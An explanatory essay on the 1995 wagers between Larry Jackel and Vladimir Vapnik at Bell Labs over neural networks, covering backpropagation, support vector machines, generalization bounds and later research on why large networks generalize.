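# Forecasts and wagers by neural network proponents in the 1990s and 2000s

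## Neural networks and their rivals at Bell Labs in 1995

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs work out rules from examples. From the mid-1990s to 2012, its researchers disagreed about one family of such programs, neural networks. Proponents publicly expected neural networks to do best on hard perception tasks, such as recognizing speech or the objects in a photograph. Skeptics publicly expected them not to, and had an alternative in a newer method, the support vector machine (SVM). In 1995, Larry Jackel, who headed a research department at AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, and his colleague Vladimir Vapnik, the leading theorist of SVMs, made bets on their forecasts.

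### How a network learns to read a digit

Jackel's department worked for years on identifying handwritten digits from small images. The input to a neural network for this task is a list of numbers, one for the darkness of each pixel. A unit in the first layer multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a smooth S-shaped function that flattens extreme values. With inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the unit's output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where f is the S-shaped function and b is the constant. The outputs of the first layer become the inputs of the second, and this continues until the last layer, which produces one score for each of the ten digits. The weights, which no one sets by hand, start out random, so the scores are useless at first.

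Training fixes that, one example at a time. The program runs the network on an image of a 2, for example, and measures the error E, which is how far the scores are from the right answer. For each weight w, it then calculates the gradient ∂E/∂w, which is how steeply E would rise or fall if the weight increased slightly. This is easy for the last layer but harder for an early one, because an early weight affects the error only through the layers after it. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate each layer's gradients from those of the layer after it, so the program can find them all in a single pass from the output back towards the pixels. To reduce E, the program then changes each weight from w to w − ε ∂E/∂w, where ε is a small constant, and moves on to the next image.

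According to *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995), Frank Rosenblatt could adjust only the weights of the final unit in the perceptrons of the early 1960s, leaving the earlier ones fixed. Backpropagation made it possible to train all the layers together, so a network could learn its own intermediate features.

However, a plain network of this kind ignores which pixels are neighbours, and it has to learn to detect the same stroke separately in the top left corner and the bottom right. The convolutional network, which Yann LeCun developed for digit reading, has some knowledge of images built into its design. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes a mature version, LeNet-5. Each unit in its first layer takes input from a patch of only 5 by 5 pixels. The units form six groups, and all the units in a group share the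 same 25 weights and one constant, so each group acts as one small filter sliding over the whole image. As a result, the layer has 122,304 connections but just 156 adjustable parameters. The next layer averages over blocks of 2 by 2, because the designers reasoned that the exact position of a stroke's end hardly matters and may even be misleading. Further layers combine strokes into larger shapes. The whole network has 345,308 connections and about 60,000 adjustable parameters. Backpropagation sets the filters too, without an engineer specifying that they should detect edges or loops.

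### The support vector machine

An SVM separates two classes, for instance 2s from everything else. Think of each image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, and suppose that a flat boundary can divide the two classes. Usually a great many boundaries can. The SVM picks the one with the widest margin, meaning the largest empty gap between the classes. In the notation of Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, the boundary consists of the points x where w·x + b = 0, and every training example xᵢ has to satisfy

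yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1,

where yᵢ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The margin then comes to 2/‖w‖, so the widest margin goes with the smallest ‖w‖². Only the examples on the very edge of the gap affect the answer; these are the support vectors, and one could delete all the others without moving the boundary.

Flat boundaries in pixel space are rarely good enough. One remedy is to add features, such as the products of pairs of pixels, and look for a flat boundary in the larger space. This quickly gets out of hand: Cortes and Vapnik point out that polynomials of degree 4 or 5 on 200 inputs may call for a space of a billion dimensions. The way round is the kernel. An SVM needs only the dot products between examples, and for suitable features a short formula on the original pixels delivers the dot product directly. With images of two pixels, u and v,

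(u·v)² = u₁²v₁² + 2u₁u₂v₁v₂ + u₂²v₂²,

which is exactly the dot product of (u₁², √2u₁u₂, u₂²) with the corresponding list for v. The program squares one number and never writes the features down. A kernel, then, is a fixed measure of similarity between two examples, and the designer picks it before training starts.

SVM training has a single best solution. The features are fixed, so only w and b are unknown. The quantity to minimize, ‖w‖², is shaped like a bowl, and each training example rules out the values of w and b on one side of a flat boundary. The part of the bowl that remains has one lowest point, which any sound procedure will reach from any start. In a multilayer network, the weights that make the features are also unknown. They affect the error through later layers of nonlinear units, so the error surface has many valleys. Some are harmless duplicates, because swapping two units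 in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's answers. Others may be worse than the best one, and stepping downhill does not reveal which kind of valley the program is in. Cortes and Vapnik therefore wrote that backpropagation minimizes the error "locally".

When the classes overlap, minimizing the number of training errors is in general computationally intractable. Cortes and Vapnik instead penalized the total amount by which examples violate the margin, which made the problem convex again, with a unique solution.

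LeCun and colleagues reported that local minima did not seem to be a major problem for multilayer networks in practice. They called this "somewhat of a theoretical mystery". Their only explanation was a conjecture that an oversized network has extra dimensions through which training can get past a bad region. The engineers had a method that worked but no proof that it should, which understandably bothered a theorist.

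SVMs had such a gap too. Their theory is about capacity, a learning machine's ability to fit any training set. Burges compares a machine with too much capacity to a botanist with a photographic memory, who denies that a new tree is a tree because its number of leaves matches nothing she has seen. Cortes and Vapnik could cite a reassuring result. If a maximum-margin boundary separates the training data without error, its expected error rate on new data is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples, regardless of the number of dimensions. On real data, they found that ratio to be as low as 0.03. Yet Burges, who worked on SVMs at Bell Labs, conceded that no theory so far guaranteed that they would perform well on new examples.

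He also noted a practical weakness of SVMs. If the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same way, a large class of SVMs would give the same results as before, while the best neural networks would do much worse. The basic SVM made no use of the layout of an image, which convolutional networks exploit. Researchers had to build such knowledge into the kernel by hand, as some did.

### Jackel's department

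Researchers developed both methods in the Adaptive Systems Research Department in Holmdel, New Jersey. Law (2023), in *Bell Labs and the ‘neural’ network, 1986–1996*, writes that Jackel and Richard Howard founded the department in 1984, while LeCun, in *Image Processing Research Dept at AT&T Labs Research*, gives the year as 1985. It began as a hardware group that aimed to build silicon chips with the dense connections of a neural network. The US Postal Service supplied the handwriting samples, which were ZIP codes on real envelopes.

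LeCun joined Bell Labs in October 1988, after a year in Toronto with Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped popularize backpropagation. He told Tom Mitchell, in the podcast *Machine Learning*, that he brought working code for convolutional networks, found about 7,000 digits waiting (a huge collection for the time), and within two months had beaten every earlier result on them. According to Law, the department's 1988 system got 6 percent of digits wrong, LeCun's first network 5 percent, and an improved one 3.4 percent in 1990; the group put the human error rate at about 2.5 percent. Law also stresses how much people did to prepare the data. Postal contractors had cut the ZIP codes into single digits, and researchers had removed stray marks, so these error rates are for cleaned data.

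The SVM had a more accidental origin. In *Data Mining History*, Guyon recalls that around 1991 everybody in the group was working on multilayer networks. She also recalls heated discussions with Vapnik, who shared her office and was promoting a margin algorithm he had invented in the 1960s. Her husband, Bernhard Boser, who designed neural network chips, decided to program Vapnik's algorithm in the three months before the couple moved to Berkeley. It did well. Vapnik then suggested adding products of features, and Guyon proposed using a kernel instead. Vapnik resisted at first because the kernel idea came from a rival team at his old institute in Russia, but Boser tried it anyway.

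These researchers are hard to sort into two camps. Léon Bottou, who had written neural network software with LeCun as a student in Paris, arrived in 1991 and went to work with Vapnik. In *Locally Regularized Learning Systems*, Bottou recalls that their method set the record on the postal digits with a 3.3 percent error rate, and that three months later another colleague, Patrice Simard, reached 2.5 percent with a way of comparing shapes that tolerates small distortions. For a while, the department's best digit reader was not a neural network, although the department was famous for them. Jackel and Vapnik were also co-authors a year before they bet against each other. ML Anthology's *Jackel, Lawrence D* lists two 1994 papers on combining several classifiers that they wrote with Harris Drucker, Corinna Cortes and LeCun.

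They disagreed about where features should come from. LeCun told Mitchell that he thought the SVM was a really cool idea but also a tangent, because it did nothing for the problem he cared about, learning the features.

### What happened between 1986 and 2012

Any judgement of the forecasts needs dates to hold them against. These are the main ones.

- 1986: David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams publish the paper that popularizes backpropagation, and enthusiasm for neural networks surges.
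- 1996: AT&T breaks up and the digit-reading project dissolves. LeCun takes over what remains of Jackel's group and turns to image compression.
- Late 1990s: SVMs and other kernel methods, along with probabilistic models, push neural networks out of the centre of machine learning research, even as banks use them to read checks.
- 2002 to 2007: LeCun returns to neural networks in 2002. He, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio set about rebuilding a community, with Canadian research money, under the new name "deep learning". In 2007 NIPS, the field's main conference, turns down their workshop; they hold it unofficially and hundreds of people come.
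- 2009 to 2012: speech recognition gives way first. Hinton's group gets surprisingly good results in 2009 with a network trained on graphics chips, and IBM and Microsoft take an interest at about the same time.
- 2012: a convolutional network wins the ImageNet contest in object recognition.

The evidence for the low point in the middle of this list is largely memory, much of it from LeCun, who had reasons to feel slighted. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, published in Understanding AI, includes a similar recollection from its author, who took an artificial intelligence course at Princeton in the autumn of 2008. The lecture and the textbook both left the distinct impression that neural networks had become a backwater.

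ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues assembled. The ImageNet contest used about 1.2 million of them for training, in 1,000 categories, and SVM entries won it in 2010 and 2011. The usual measure is the top-5 error rate, the share of test images for which the correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) report rates of 15.3 percent for their winning entry and 26.2 percent for the runner-up in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

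According to the fuller results in the reprinted *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the winning error rate came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection of 15 million images. Five networks without that extra training reached 16.4 percent, and a single one reached 18.2 percent, which would still have won by eight points. The runner-up also averaged several classifiers, which used Fisher vectors, a fixed method of summarizing patches of an image.

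According to Understanding AI, AlexNet's design had little that LeCun's networks of the 1990s lacked. The main difference was size. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, compared with 60,000 in LeNet-5, and took five to six days to train on two graphics chips. Krizhevsky and colleagues did add some new techniques, including a simpler unit that made training several times faster, and they wrote that they could not have experimented with networks that large without it. Computer vision researchers switched to neural networks within a year or two. LeCun has said, probably exaggerating slightly, that in 2012 the field's leading conference would not accept a paper that used neural networks, and that by 2014 it would not accept one without them.

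## The two wagers and what they reveal about belief

At the end of a 2012 video lecture on the history of backpropagation, Hinton showed his students the document in which Jackel and Vapnik had recorded their bets. He paraphrased the terms, and the terms below follow his paraphrase, which may be looser than the original.

| | The theory bet | The usage bet |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | People will understand why big neural networks trained with backpropagation work well on large data sets | Nobody will be using big neural networks like that |
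| Deadline | 2000 | 2005 |
| Bet that the claim would come true | Jackel | Vapnik |
| Bet that it would not | Vapnik | Jackel |
| Side clause | Vapnik wins anyway if he is the one who works it out | Hinton mentions none |

Hinton added that the theory bet required a theoretical understanding, with conditions and bounds. A good practical feel for the networks would not have won Jackel the bet. A condition would state when a network will do well on new examples, and a bound would be a proven upper limit on its error rate on those examples.

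Some bounds already existed, though. In Piatetsky's *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab* (2014), LeCun points out that neural networks have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples a machine can fit however they are labeled. A finite VC dimension is enough to prove a bound. In FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, a selection of his replies to readers in 2014, he calls these bounds and the ones for SVMs useless in practice. If any bound had counted, Jackel would have won as soon as he made the bet. The two men presumably meant a bound tight enough to explain the networks' good results, but Hinton mentions no threshold.

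LeCun reportedly signed as the witness. Hinton does not mention a stake, but Dellinger writes in *Facebook just hired the ‘father of statistical learning’* that the bettors wagered expensive dinners.

### A retelling with the wrong bettor

Dellinger, reporting on Vapnik's move to Facebook in 2014, took the story of the bets from Wired. The deadlines he gives match Hinton's, but he says LeCun bet against Vapnik and doesn't mention Jackel. The mistake is easy to make because LeCun was famous by then, ran the laboratory Vapnik was joining, and had been arguing with him about neural networks since the early 1990s. If LeCun did witness the document, his name was on it as well.

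Dellinger's account also differs in details other than who made the bets. He says Vapnik bet that the networks would still be a mystery in 2000, but he does not mention conditions, bounds or the side clause. He also says Vapnik bet that nobody would be using LeCun's networks in 2005. That would narrow the usage bet to convolutional networks, whereas Hinton's version covers any big network trained with backpropagation.

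The wrong name matters most for the theory bet. Jackel bet on a theory by 2000, and naming LeCun instead credits him with a forecast he may never have made. It would have been an odd forecast for LeCun. He told Piatetsky that he had answered Vapnik by saying that controlling capacity was "somewhat secondary" to computing complex functions with a limited amount of computation, and in 2014 he was still telling Reddit readers that the theory of deep learning was wide open. Those are later remarks, though, and he may have been more hopeful about theory in 1995.

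### One dinner each

According to Dellinger, Vapnik won the theory bet and lost the usage bet. Hinton likewise told his students that both men had been wrong, because no adequate theory had arrived by 2000 and people were still using the networks in 2005. Each man therefore owed the other a dinner, and the debts cancel. Neither Hinton nor Dellinger says whether anyone bought a meal.

Across the two wagers, Jackel bet that people would both understand neural networks and use them, while Vapnik bet, leaving aside his side clause, that they would do neither. People used the networks without understanding them, a combination neither man had bet on.

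Both pairs of bets would make sense to someone who thought a method needs a good theory to survive. There is no evidence that either man reasoned this way, but LeCun thinks much of the field did. He told Mitchell that researchers dropped neural networks because the theory was unsatisfactory, even though the networks performed well, and he called this "completely wrong methodologically".

Hinton concluded more broadly that the networks had been held back by practical obstacles, namely slow computers and small data sets, rather than theoretical ones. He may well be right, but neither bet was about that question. Jackel could expect a theory by 2000 without thinking that the lack of one was the main obstacle. Hinton was also a participant in the wider argument, and he said this in the year his own group won the ImageNet contest.

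### What an even bet implies

Neither Hinton nor Dellinger mentions odds, so the natural reading is one dinner against one dinner. Suppose a dinner is worth D to a bettor who thinks he will win with probability p. His expected gain is

pD − (1 − p)D = (2p − 1)D,

which is positive only if p is greater than 1/2. If the dinner was all he cared about, then, each man thought his own side of each bet more likely than not. That is a lower limit on his confidence, and a weak one. A man who is 51 percent sure accepts the same bet as a man who is 99 percent sure.

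Uneven stakes would have revealed more about how confident each man was. Someone who risks *a* dinners to win *b* dinners needs a probability of winning greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If Vapnik had offered five dinners against one that nobody would be using the networks in 2005, he would have had to be more than 83 percent sure. If Jackel had refused those odds, he would have been giving the networks less than a one in six chance of still being in use.

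Each man accepted both bets, but the document doesn't show that either expected to win both. If Jackel gave himself a 60 percent chance on each, and the outcomes were independent, he would have put his chance of winning both at 36 percent.

### The side clause

Under the side clause, Jackel won the theory bet only if somebody other than Vapnik found the explanation. Let t be the probability that anyone finds it by 2000, and let s be the probability that, if someone does, it is Vapnik. Jackel's chance of winning is then t(1 − s), and an even bet is worth taking only if

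t(1 − s) > 1/2.

If Jackel thought there was a one in four chance that any explanation would come from Vapnik, he had to be more than two-thirds sure that one was coming for the bet to favor him. If he thought Vapnik was as likely to find it as everyone else put together, he could not expect to come out ahead even if he was certain of an explanation. By accepting, Jackel showed more confidence that a theory was coming than a plain even bet would have required, and some confidence that it would come from someone else.

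The clause has the opposite effect for Vapnik. He wins unless somebody else finds the explanation, so the bet favors him if t(1 − s) is less than 1/2. Suppose he thought an explanation by 2000 was 80 percent likely and that, if one was found, he had an even chance of being the one to find it. There would then be a 40 percent chance that someone else found it and a 60 percent chance that he won the bet. He could therefore have expected a theory of neural networks by 2000 and still have bet against Jackel.

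This matters because Vapnik was an obvious candidate to find the explanation. LeCun told Piatetsky that Vapnik "really believes in his bounds" and that he worried neural networks had no comparably good way of controlling capacity. This gap was in the area of theory where Vapnik was the leading expert. He may have thought that nobody could fill it, or that nobody else could, and the bet is compatible with either view.

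The clause also ensured that Vapnik would not owe Jackel a dinner for proving one of the most important theorems of his own career. It may equally have been a joke at Jackel's expense, implying that Vapnik was the person in the building most likely to explain Jackel's networks.

### How literally to take "nobody"

The word "nobody" makes Vapnik's claim in the usage bet very strong. If a hypothetical 1,000 groups were using big networks in 1995 and each decided independently whether to continue, each group's chance of continuing would have to be below 0.07 percent to give an even chance that all of them had stopped by 2005. Vapnik also had reason to know that the networks were being developed for products. LeCun says in the FastML selection that in 1996, the year after the bet, AT&T and NCR deployed a check reader that used a convolutional network.

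Read literally, the usage bet heavily favored Jackel. Even someone who expected neural networks to shrink to a handful of stubborn users would gladly have taken his side. So his acceptance hardly shows that he expected networks to thrive, let alone to beat SVMs at recognizing speech or photographs. Neither bet was about which method would do best, the main point in dispute between proponents and skeptics.

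More likely, Vapnik meant that nobody serious would be using them. He put his name to a kinder description in a joint abstract with LeCun, Bengio and two others. *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition* states that only a few learning algorithms can cope with very large numbers of samples and high-dimensional inputs, then names neural networks and SVMs as examples of gradient-based learning. It gives their address as AT&T Labs, a name that dates from after the company's break-up, which suggests that they wrote it after the bet. Vapnik is listed last and may not have weighed every word, but the abstract is hard to reconcile with a firm belief that one of the two methods was about to disappear.

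The looser reading is more believable, but it leaves open who counts as serious. Bettors can avoid this problem by agreeing on something to count. *Place Your Bets*, by Schaekermann, Homan and colleagues, does this in a column on scientific bets in AI Magazine. It turns the question of whether machine learning will outgrow human labelling into a claim about whether the percentage of machine learning papers at three named conferences that use human-labelled data would be lower in 2025 than in an earlier year. Jackel and Vapnik could have picked the share of papers at the 2005 NIPS conference that trained a network with backpropagation. A threshold of 1 percent would have been a severe test of Vapnik's view, and one of 20 percent a real test of Jackel's.

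### Friendship and teasing

The calculations so far assume that each man cared only about the dinner. Colleagues also bet because it is fun. If making the bet is worth f to a man whatever the result, he will accept as long as

p > 1/2 − f/(2D).

If the bettor values the fun of betting at half a dinner, he accepts at any chance of winning above 25 percent. If he values it at a whole dinner, he accepts at any chance at all, so the bet is no evidence of what he believes. Losing a dinner bet is also a mild loss, since the loser usually eats too.

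Pride has the opposite effect. Suppose that losing in front of the department would hurt as much as paying for four more dinners, and that winning would please just as much. With the fun still worth half a dinner, the threshold rises back to 45 percent. Some pride was probably at stake in a written bet between two prominent researchers, but there is no way to measure how much.

The two men were close enough to tease each other, and LeCun remembers the whole department sitting along the same corridor. *Learning Algorithms For Classification* (Le Cun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995), a comparison of methods on handwritten digits published in the year of the bets, lists both bettors among its eleven authors. They disagreed about what the paper's results meant for larger problems and later years. Since both had put their names to the comparison, the disagreement can hardly have come from one of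 them not knowing the other's results.

It is hard to tell how seriously Jackel took his side. He had built a department around neural networks, which suggests he meant it, but he also made room for rival methods. LeCun told Mitchell that Jackel mostly ran the annual Snowbird workshop, where neural network researchers first learned about Bayesian networks, a competing approach that represents knowledge as probabilistic links between variables.

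There is better evidence of Vapnik's conviction, some of it from long after he lost the usage bet. *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (Lipton, 2015) describes him telling an audience that real knowledge comes only from understanding mathematics, and that he was "not so smart as to invent anything". He challenged his listeners to define deep learning, and most were reluctant to try. When some said it was inspired by biology, he asked whether they knew how the brain works. His manner was teasing, but his position was the one LeCun remembered from Bell Labs. That position is about what counts as knowledge, though, and he could have held it just as firmly whether he gave the networks a 5 percent or a 45 percent chance of lasting until 2005.

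## What would count as understanding why large networks work

In 1995, the year of the bets, the Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman listed questions about neural networks that he considered largely unanswered: why networks with very many parameters do not overfit their data, what their effective number of parameters is, why training does not get stuck in a poor local minimum, and when training should stop (Breiman, 1995, *Reflections After Refereeing Papers for NIPS*). Jackel had in effect bet that somebody would have the answers by 2000.

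Overfitting is the central puzzle. The digit readers at Bell Labs did well on new digits even though they had thousands of weights. A polynomial with 21 coefficients can pass exactly through 21 measurements, errors included, but it often swings wildly between them and is no help in predicting the next one. By the same reasoning, a network with as many weights as training images should memorize the images and fail on new ones.

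Breiman thought the field already had far too many theorems, and the networks did not especially impress him either. On images of healthy and diseased bones, networks at the Mayo Clinic got 95 percent of test cases right, while crude runs of CART, a decision-tree program he had helped to develop, got 96 percent. But he did see uses for theory. A reader's comment on *The State of Tight Bounds*, a blog post from about 2005, quotes his list, which includes comfort ("We knew it worked, but it's nice to have a proof") and insight ("Aha! So that's why it works"). Who won the theory bet depends partly on which of these a judge requires.

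### The Vapnik-Chervonenkis bound

Vapnik already had a theory of the comforting kind. He and Alexey Chervonenkis had worked out a bound on error rates, known as a generalization bound. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, which he wrote at Bell Labs in the early 1990s, gives it in this form for a classifier that answers yes or no:

p < ν + √( [h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln η] / n ).

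Here p is the error rate on new examples, ν is the error rate on the training examples, and n is the number of training examples. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − η, so η is the risk of it failing, say 0.05. The classifier's VC dimension is h. For a straight line on a plane, h is 3, because a line can split some set of three points into two classes in every possible way, but no set of four.

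The square-root term is a penalty for flexibility, and it shrinks as n grows relative to h. A classifier that makes few mistakes on a training set much larger than its h will therefore almost certainly do well on new examples. The bound covers every setting of the weights at once, so it applies to whichever setting training finds. It assumes only that the training examples and the new ones are drawn independently from the same source.

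LeNet-5 has about 60,000 parameters, and MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. The exact h of such a network is hard to work out, so take the number of parameters as a crude stand-in. For a flat boundary the two numbers are equal. For a multilayer network h can be larger, which would only make the bound looser. With h = n = 60,000 and η = 0.05, the penalty is

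√( ln 2 + 1 + 3/60,000 ) ≈ √1.69 ≈ 1.3.

This bound guarantees that LeNet-5's error rate on new digits will be no higher than its training error plus 130 percentage points. The bound is vacuous because no classifier can be wrong more than 100 percent of the time. LeNet-5's measured error rate was about 0.8 percent. Vapnik also gives a version that tightens faster for classifiers with few training errors, but with h equal to n, that bound is even higher.

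More images would reduce the penalty, but slowly. With the same h, it drops below 100 percent at about 160,000 images. Reducing it to one percentage point would take about 8 billion images.

Researchers had reason to suspect early on that the bound was too pessimistic. *Can Neural Networks Do Better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* (1990) measured the average performance of networks trained on various simple functions. On some functions, the error fell exponentially as the number of examples m grew, while the bound guaranteed only a decline in proportion to 1/m. On others, the error did fall in proportion to 1/m.

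Bottou (2014), in *Making Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds accurate*, traced why the bounds are loose for LeNet-5. He trained the network on 500 MNIST digits and tested it on another 500, repeating this for 1,000 random splits of the same 1,000 digits. The median test error was 14 percent, while the usual kind of bound came to 125 percent. The bound is so high partly because it allows for the worst possible source of data, and partly because it allows for all of the about 10³⁰¹ patterns of mistakes the network could conceivably make on the 1,000 digits, including patterns that no sensible training method would produce.

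Bottou then tried counting only the patterns that training produced. A count of 62 would have made the bound match the observed error, and even 100 million would have given a reasonable estimate. He gave up after 18,000 training runs had produced 18,000 different patterns. When he grouped similar patterns together, he got a bound within a factor of two of the real test error. So a bound of this general type can come close for a real network. But he needed thousands of training runs to get it, and they showed that training stays within a small set of reasonable solutions without explaining why.

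### Bartlett and the size of the weights

Jackel's best case rests on the work of Peter Bartlett, a learning theorist. In a conference paper in 1996 and a fuller article in 1998, Bartlett proved that the size of a network's weights can matter more than their number. Take a network with two layers of S-shaped units, and suppose that the weights coming into each unit, ignoring their signs, add up to at most A. Bartlett showed that the error rate on new examples is at most an estimate from the training set plus a penalty of roughly

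A³ √( ln d / n ),

where d is the number of inputs and n is again the number of training examples. The estimate counts examples that the network gets right only narrowly as well as those it gets wrong. The number of units does not appear in the penalty. A network with a million units gets the same guarantee as one with ten, provided that A is the same.

Intuitively, the output of a unit with small weights changes gradually as its inputs change. A network of such units cannot change its output sharply enough to pick out individual training images, however many units it has. This also gave a reason for two tricks engineers already used. Weight decay penalizes large weights, and early stopping ends training before the weights, which start small, have had time to grow.

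The numbers are less encouraging. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with 60,000 images the square root is about 0.0105. If A is 1, the penalty is about one percentage point, which would be very good. If A is 5, the penalty is 125 times as large, or about 130 percent, which is no better than the VC bound. A unit with 100 inputs reaches A = 5 when its weights average just 0.05. The exponent on A rises steeply with depth. With five layers it is 15, so even A = 2 multiplies the square root by more than 32,000. These calculations also leave out constants and some logarithmic factors.

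Bartlett's theorem also assumes that training finds a network that has small weights and fits the data well. It shows that such a network will give good results, but not that backpropagation will find one.

Both bettors knew of the idea of limiting the weights. In the paper that gives the VC bound, Vapnik lists it as one of three ways to control a network's capacity, and thanks Jackel, among others, for helping to make the paper clear to neural network researchers. He also reports that their colleague Harris Drucker used a special form of weight decay to cut a network's error rate on postal digits from 5.1 to 4.1 percent. The theory was evidently of some use in designing networks, even when its numerical guarantees were worthless.

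### Who won in 2000

On a strict reading, understanding requires conditions, and a bound that is close to the error rates of real networks, so Vapnik wins. Bartlett had supplied a condition and a bound, but a bound of 130 percent is too loose to explain an error rate of 0.8 percent.

About five years after the deadline, *The State of Tight Bounds* still listed a bound for neural networks among those that "almost work". The same list includes a bound for SVMs, so by this standard nobody fully understood Vapnik's machines either. In *Mild False Advertising (and a Good Thing Too)*, Shalizi warmly reviews the leading textbook, Martin Anthony and Bartlett's *Neural Network Learning* (1999), but warns that it is mostly not about neural networks.

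Jackel has a real case if a correct explanation in words is enough. By 1998 a theorist could have explained that counting parameters was the wrong way to measure a network's flexibility, and that small weights could keep a large network from memorizing. Later work supports the first claim and complicates the second. But this was half an explanation at best, because it didn't cover why training should find small weights.

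Under a side clause, Vapnik also wins if the explanation is his own. If the size of the weights is accepted as the explanation, he could point out that he had proposed limiting it before the bet was made. That would be a stretch, because Bartlett proved what the limit achieves. Still, Jackel needs a judge who is generous about both what counts as understanding and who gets the credit, so the fair verdict is that Vapnik won.

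### Networks that memorize random labels

If the bet had continued, Jackel's prospects would have worsened before they improved. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues reported the main setback in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), which won a best paper award at a conference the following year. They replaced the correct labels in standard image collections with random ones, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane", and trained ordinary networks on them with the same settings as before.

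On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the networks memorized the random labels perfectly, and did so quickly once they had started to make progress. On new images they were wrong 90 percent of the time, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, a network reached 95.2 percent accuracy on random training labels. So these networks could overfit as badly as anyone had feared, but they didn't when trained on the correct labels.

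This result makes any bound useless if its penalty depends only on the type of network, the training method and the number of examples. Such a bound must hold for the random labels, where the training error is zero and the test error is 90 percent, so its penalty must be at least 90 percentage points. The penalty stays the same when the correct labels are restored, so the bound can at best guarantee an error rate of no more than 90 percent on the real task.

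This argument doesn't rule out Bartlett's bound, because its penalty depends on the weights, and memorizing random labels might need larger weights. However, Zhang and colleagues also had evidence against a simple link between small weights and good results. They processed MNIST images in a way that gave a linear classifier larger weights but fewer errors on new digits, according to *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum. They also found that techniques such as weight decay helped somewhat, but that networks did well without them and could still memorize random labels when they were used.

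Hinton has a simpler explanation for why oversized networks work. In an interview with AIhub, he estimated that the brain has at least 10,000 connections for each time the eyes settle on something in a lifetime. At that rate, a network for MNIST would need about half a billion parameters. He said such a network works because it very quickly stops making errors on the training data and, with early stopping, then stops learning. That may be part of the answer, but Zhang's networks also reached zero training errors on random labels without learning anything useful.

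### Why more parameters can help

A more promising line of work started from the textbook account of overfitting, in which test error falls as a model gains parameters, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin, Daniel Hsu, Siyuan Ma and Soumik Mandal kept adding parameters past the point where textbooks usually stop. According to Communications of the ACM, they found that the error peaked sharply where a model had just enough parameters to fit every training example, then fell again as they added more. They called this pattern double descent, and it appeared in other methods as well as in neural networks.

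Belkin (2019) illustrated the mechanism in *Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization*, a lecture at MIT. He fitted a set of points exactly with a combination of 40 random features, which was just enough, and got a jagged line. With 4,000 features, the line still passed through every point but was almost smooth. When there are barely enough features, only one combination fits, and it may need very large weights. With thousands to spare, many combinations fit, and a training method that favors small weights can pick a smooth one. Extra features never force the weights up, since setting the new weights to zero gives back the old fit.

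This brings back Bartlett's idea that the size of the weights matters more than their number, and it begins to fill the gap he left. Andrea Montanari of Stanford told Communications of the ACM that training finds a perfect fit close to its random starting point, and that such solutions "somehow" have a special simplicity. In his lecture, Belkin showed Breiman's question about overfitting and said there were now "at least some answers".

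Belkin did not think that bounds like Vapnik's would supply the rest. His evidence came from a kernel machine, a close relative of the SVM, which he trained to zero training error on a ten-class problem after randomizing some of the labels in both the training and test sets. If 80 percent of the labels are random, even a perfect classifier will be wrong 72 percent of the time, because a random label matches its answer only one time in ten. Guessing is wrong 90 percent of the time. Belkin's machine had memorized all the noise in the training labels, yet it did only slightly worse on the test set than the best possible classifier.

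A bound on test error that explained this would have to fall between 72 and 90 percent. Because the training error is zero, the complexity penalty would have to account for the whole figure. Theorists often accept bounds that are off by a factor of two, but a bound that loose would be useless here. Belkin saw no reason why a measure of a model's complexity should reflect how noisy the labels are. The argument also shows that the puzzle applied to Vapnik's own family of methods as well as to neural networks.

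Kernels may also answer Breiman's question about local minima. *A New Link to an Old Model Could Crack the Mystery* (Quanta Magazine, 2021) describes proofs by several groups in 2018 that an infinitely wide network, initialized in a particular way, behaves throughout training like a kernel machine with a fixed kernel. A kernel machine's error surface is shaped like a bowl, so training is certain to reach the lowest point. If real networks behaved the same way, the mathematics behind Vapnik's machines would be part of the explanation for Jackel's networks.

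Belkin hoped this equivalence would extend to real networks. Zhang was not convinced, and told the magazine he rather hoped the equivalence was not the answer, because it would make things less interesting. A more technical objection is that the proofs assume each weight barely moves during training, so the network never learns new features. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist then at Harvard, told Communications of the ACM that learning features from data is an important part of why deep learning succeeds, so an explanation has to go beyond kernels. LeCun called the SVM a tangent for the same reason.

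### Bounds that rule something out

Bounds recovered somewhat too. The most successful approach, called PAC-Bayes, charges a network for how far training moves its weights rather than for how many it has. One chooses a probability distribution P over the weights before seeing the data, and training leads to another distribution, Q. In a standard version, the average error of networks drawn from Q exceeds their average training error by at most

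√( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / (2n) ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. KL(Q‖P) is a measure of how much Q differs from P. If it is 5,000 and there are 60,000 training images, the penalty is about 20 percentage points, whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion.

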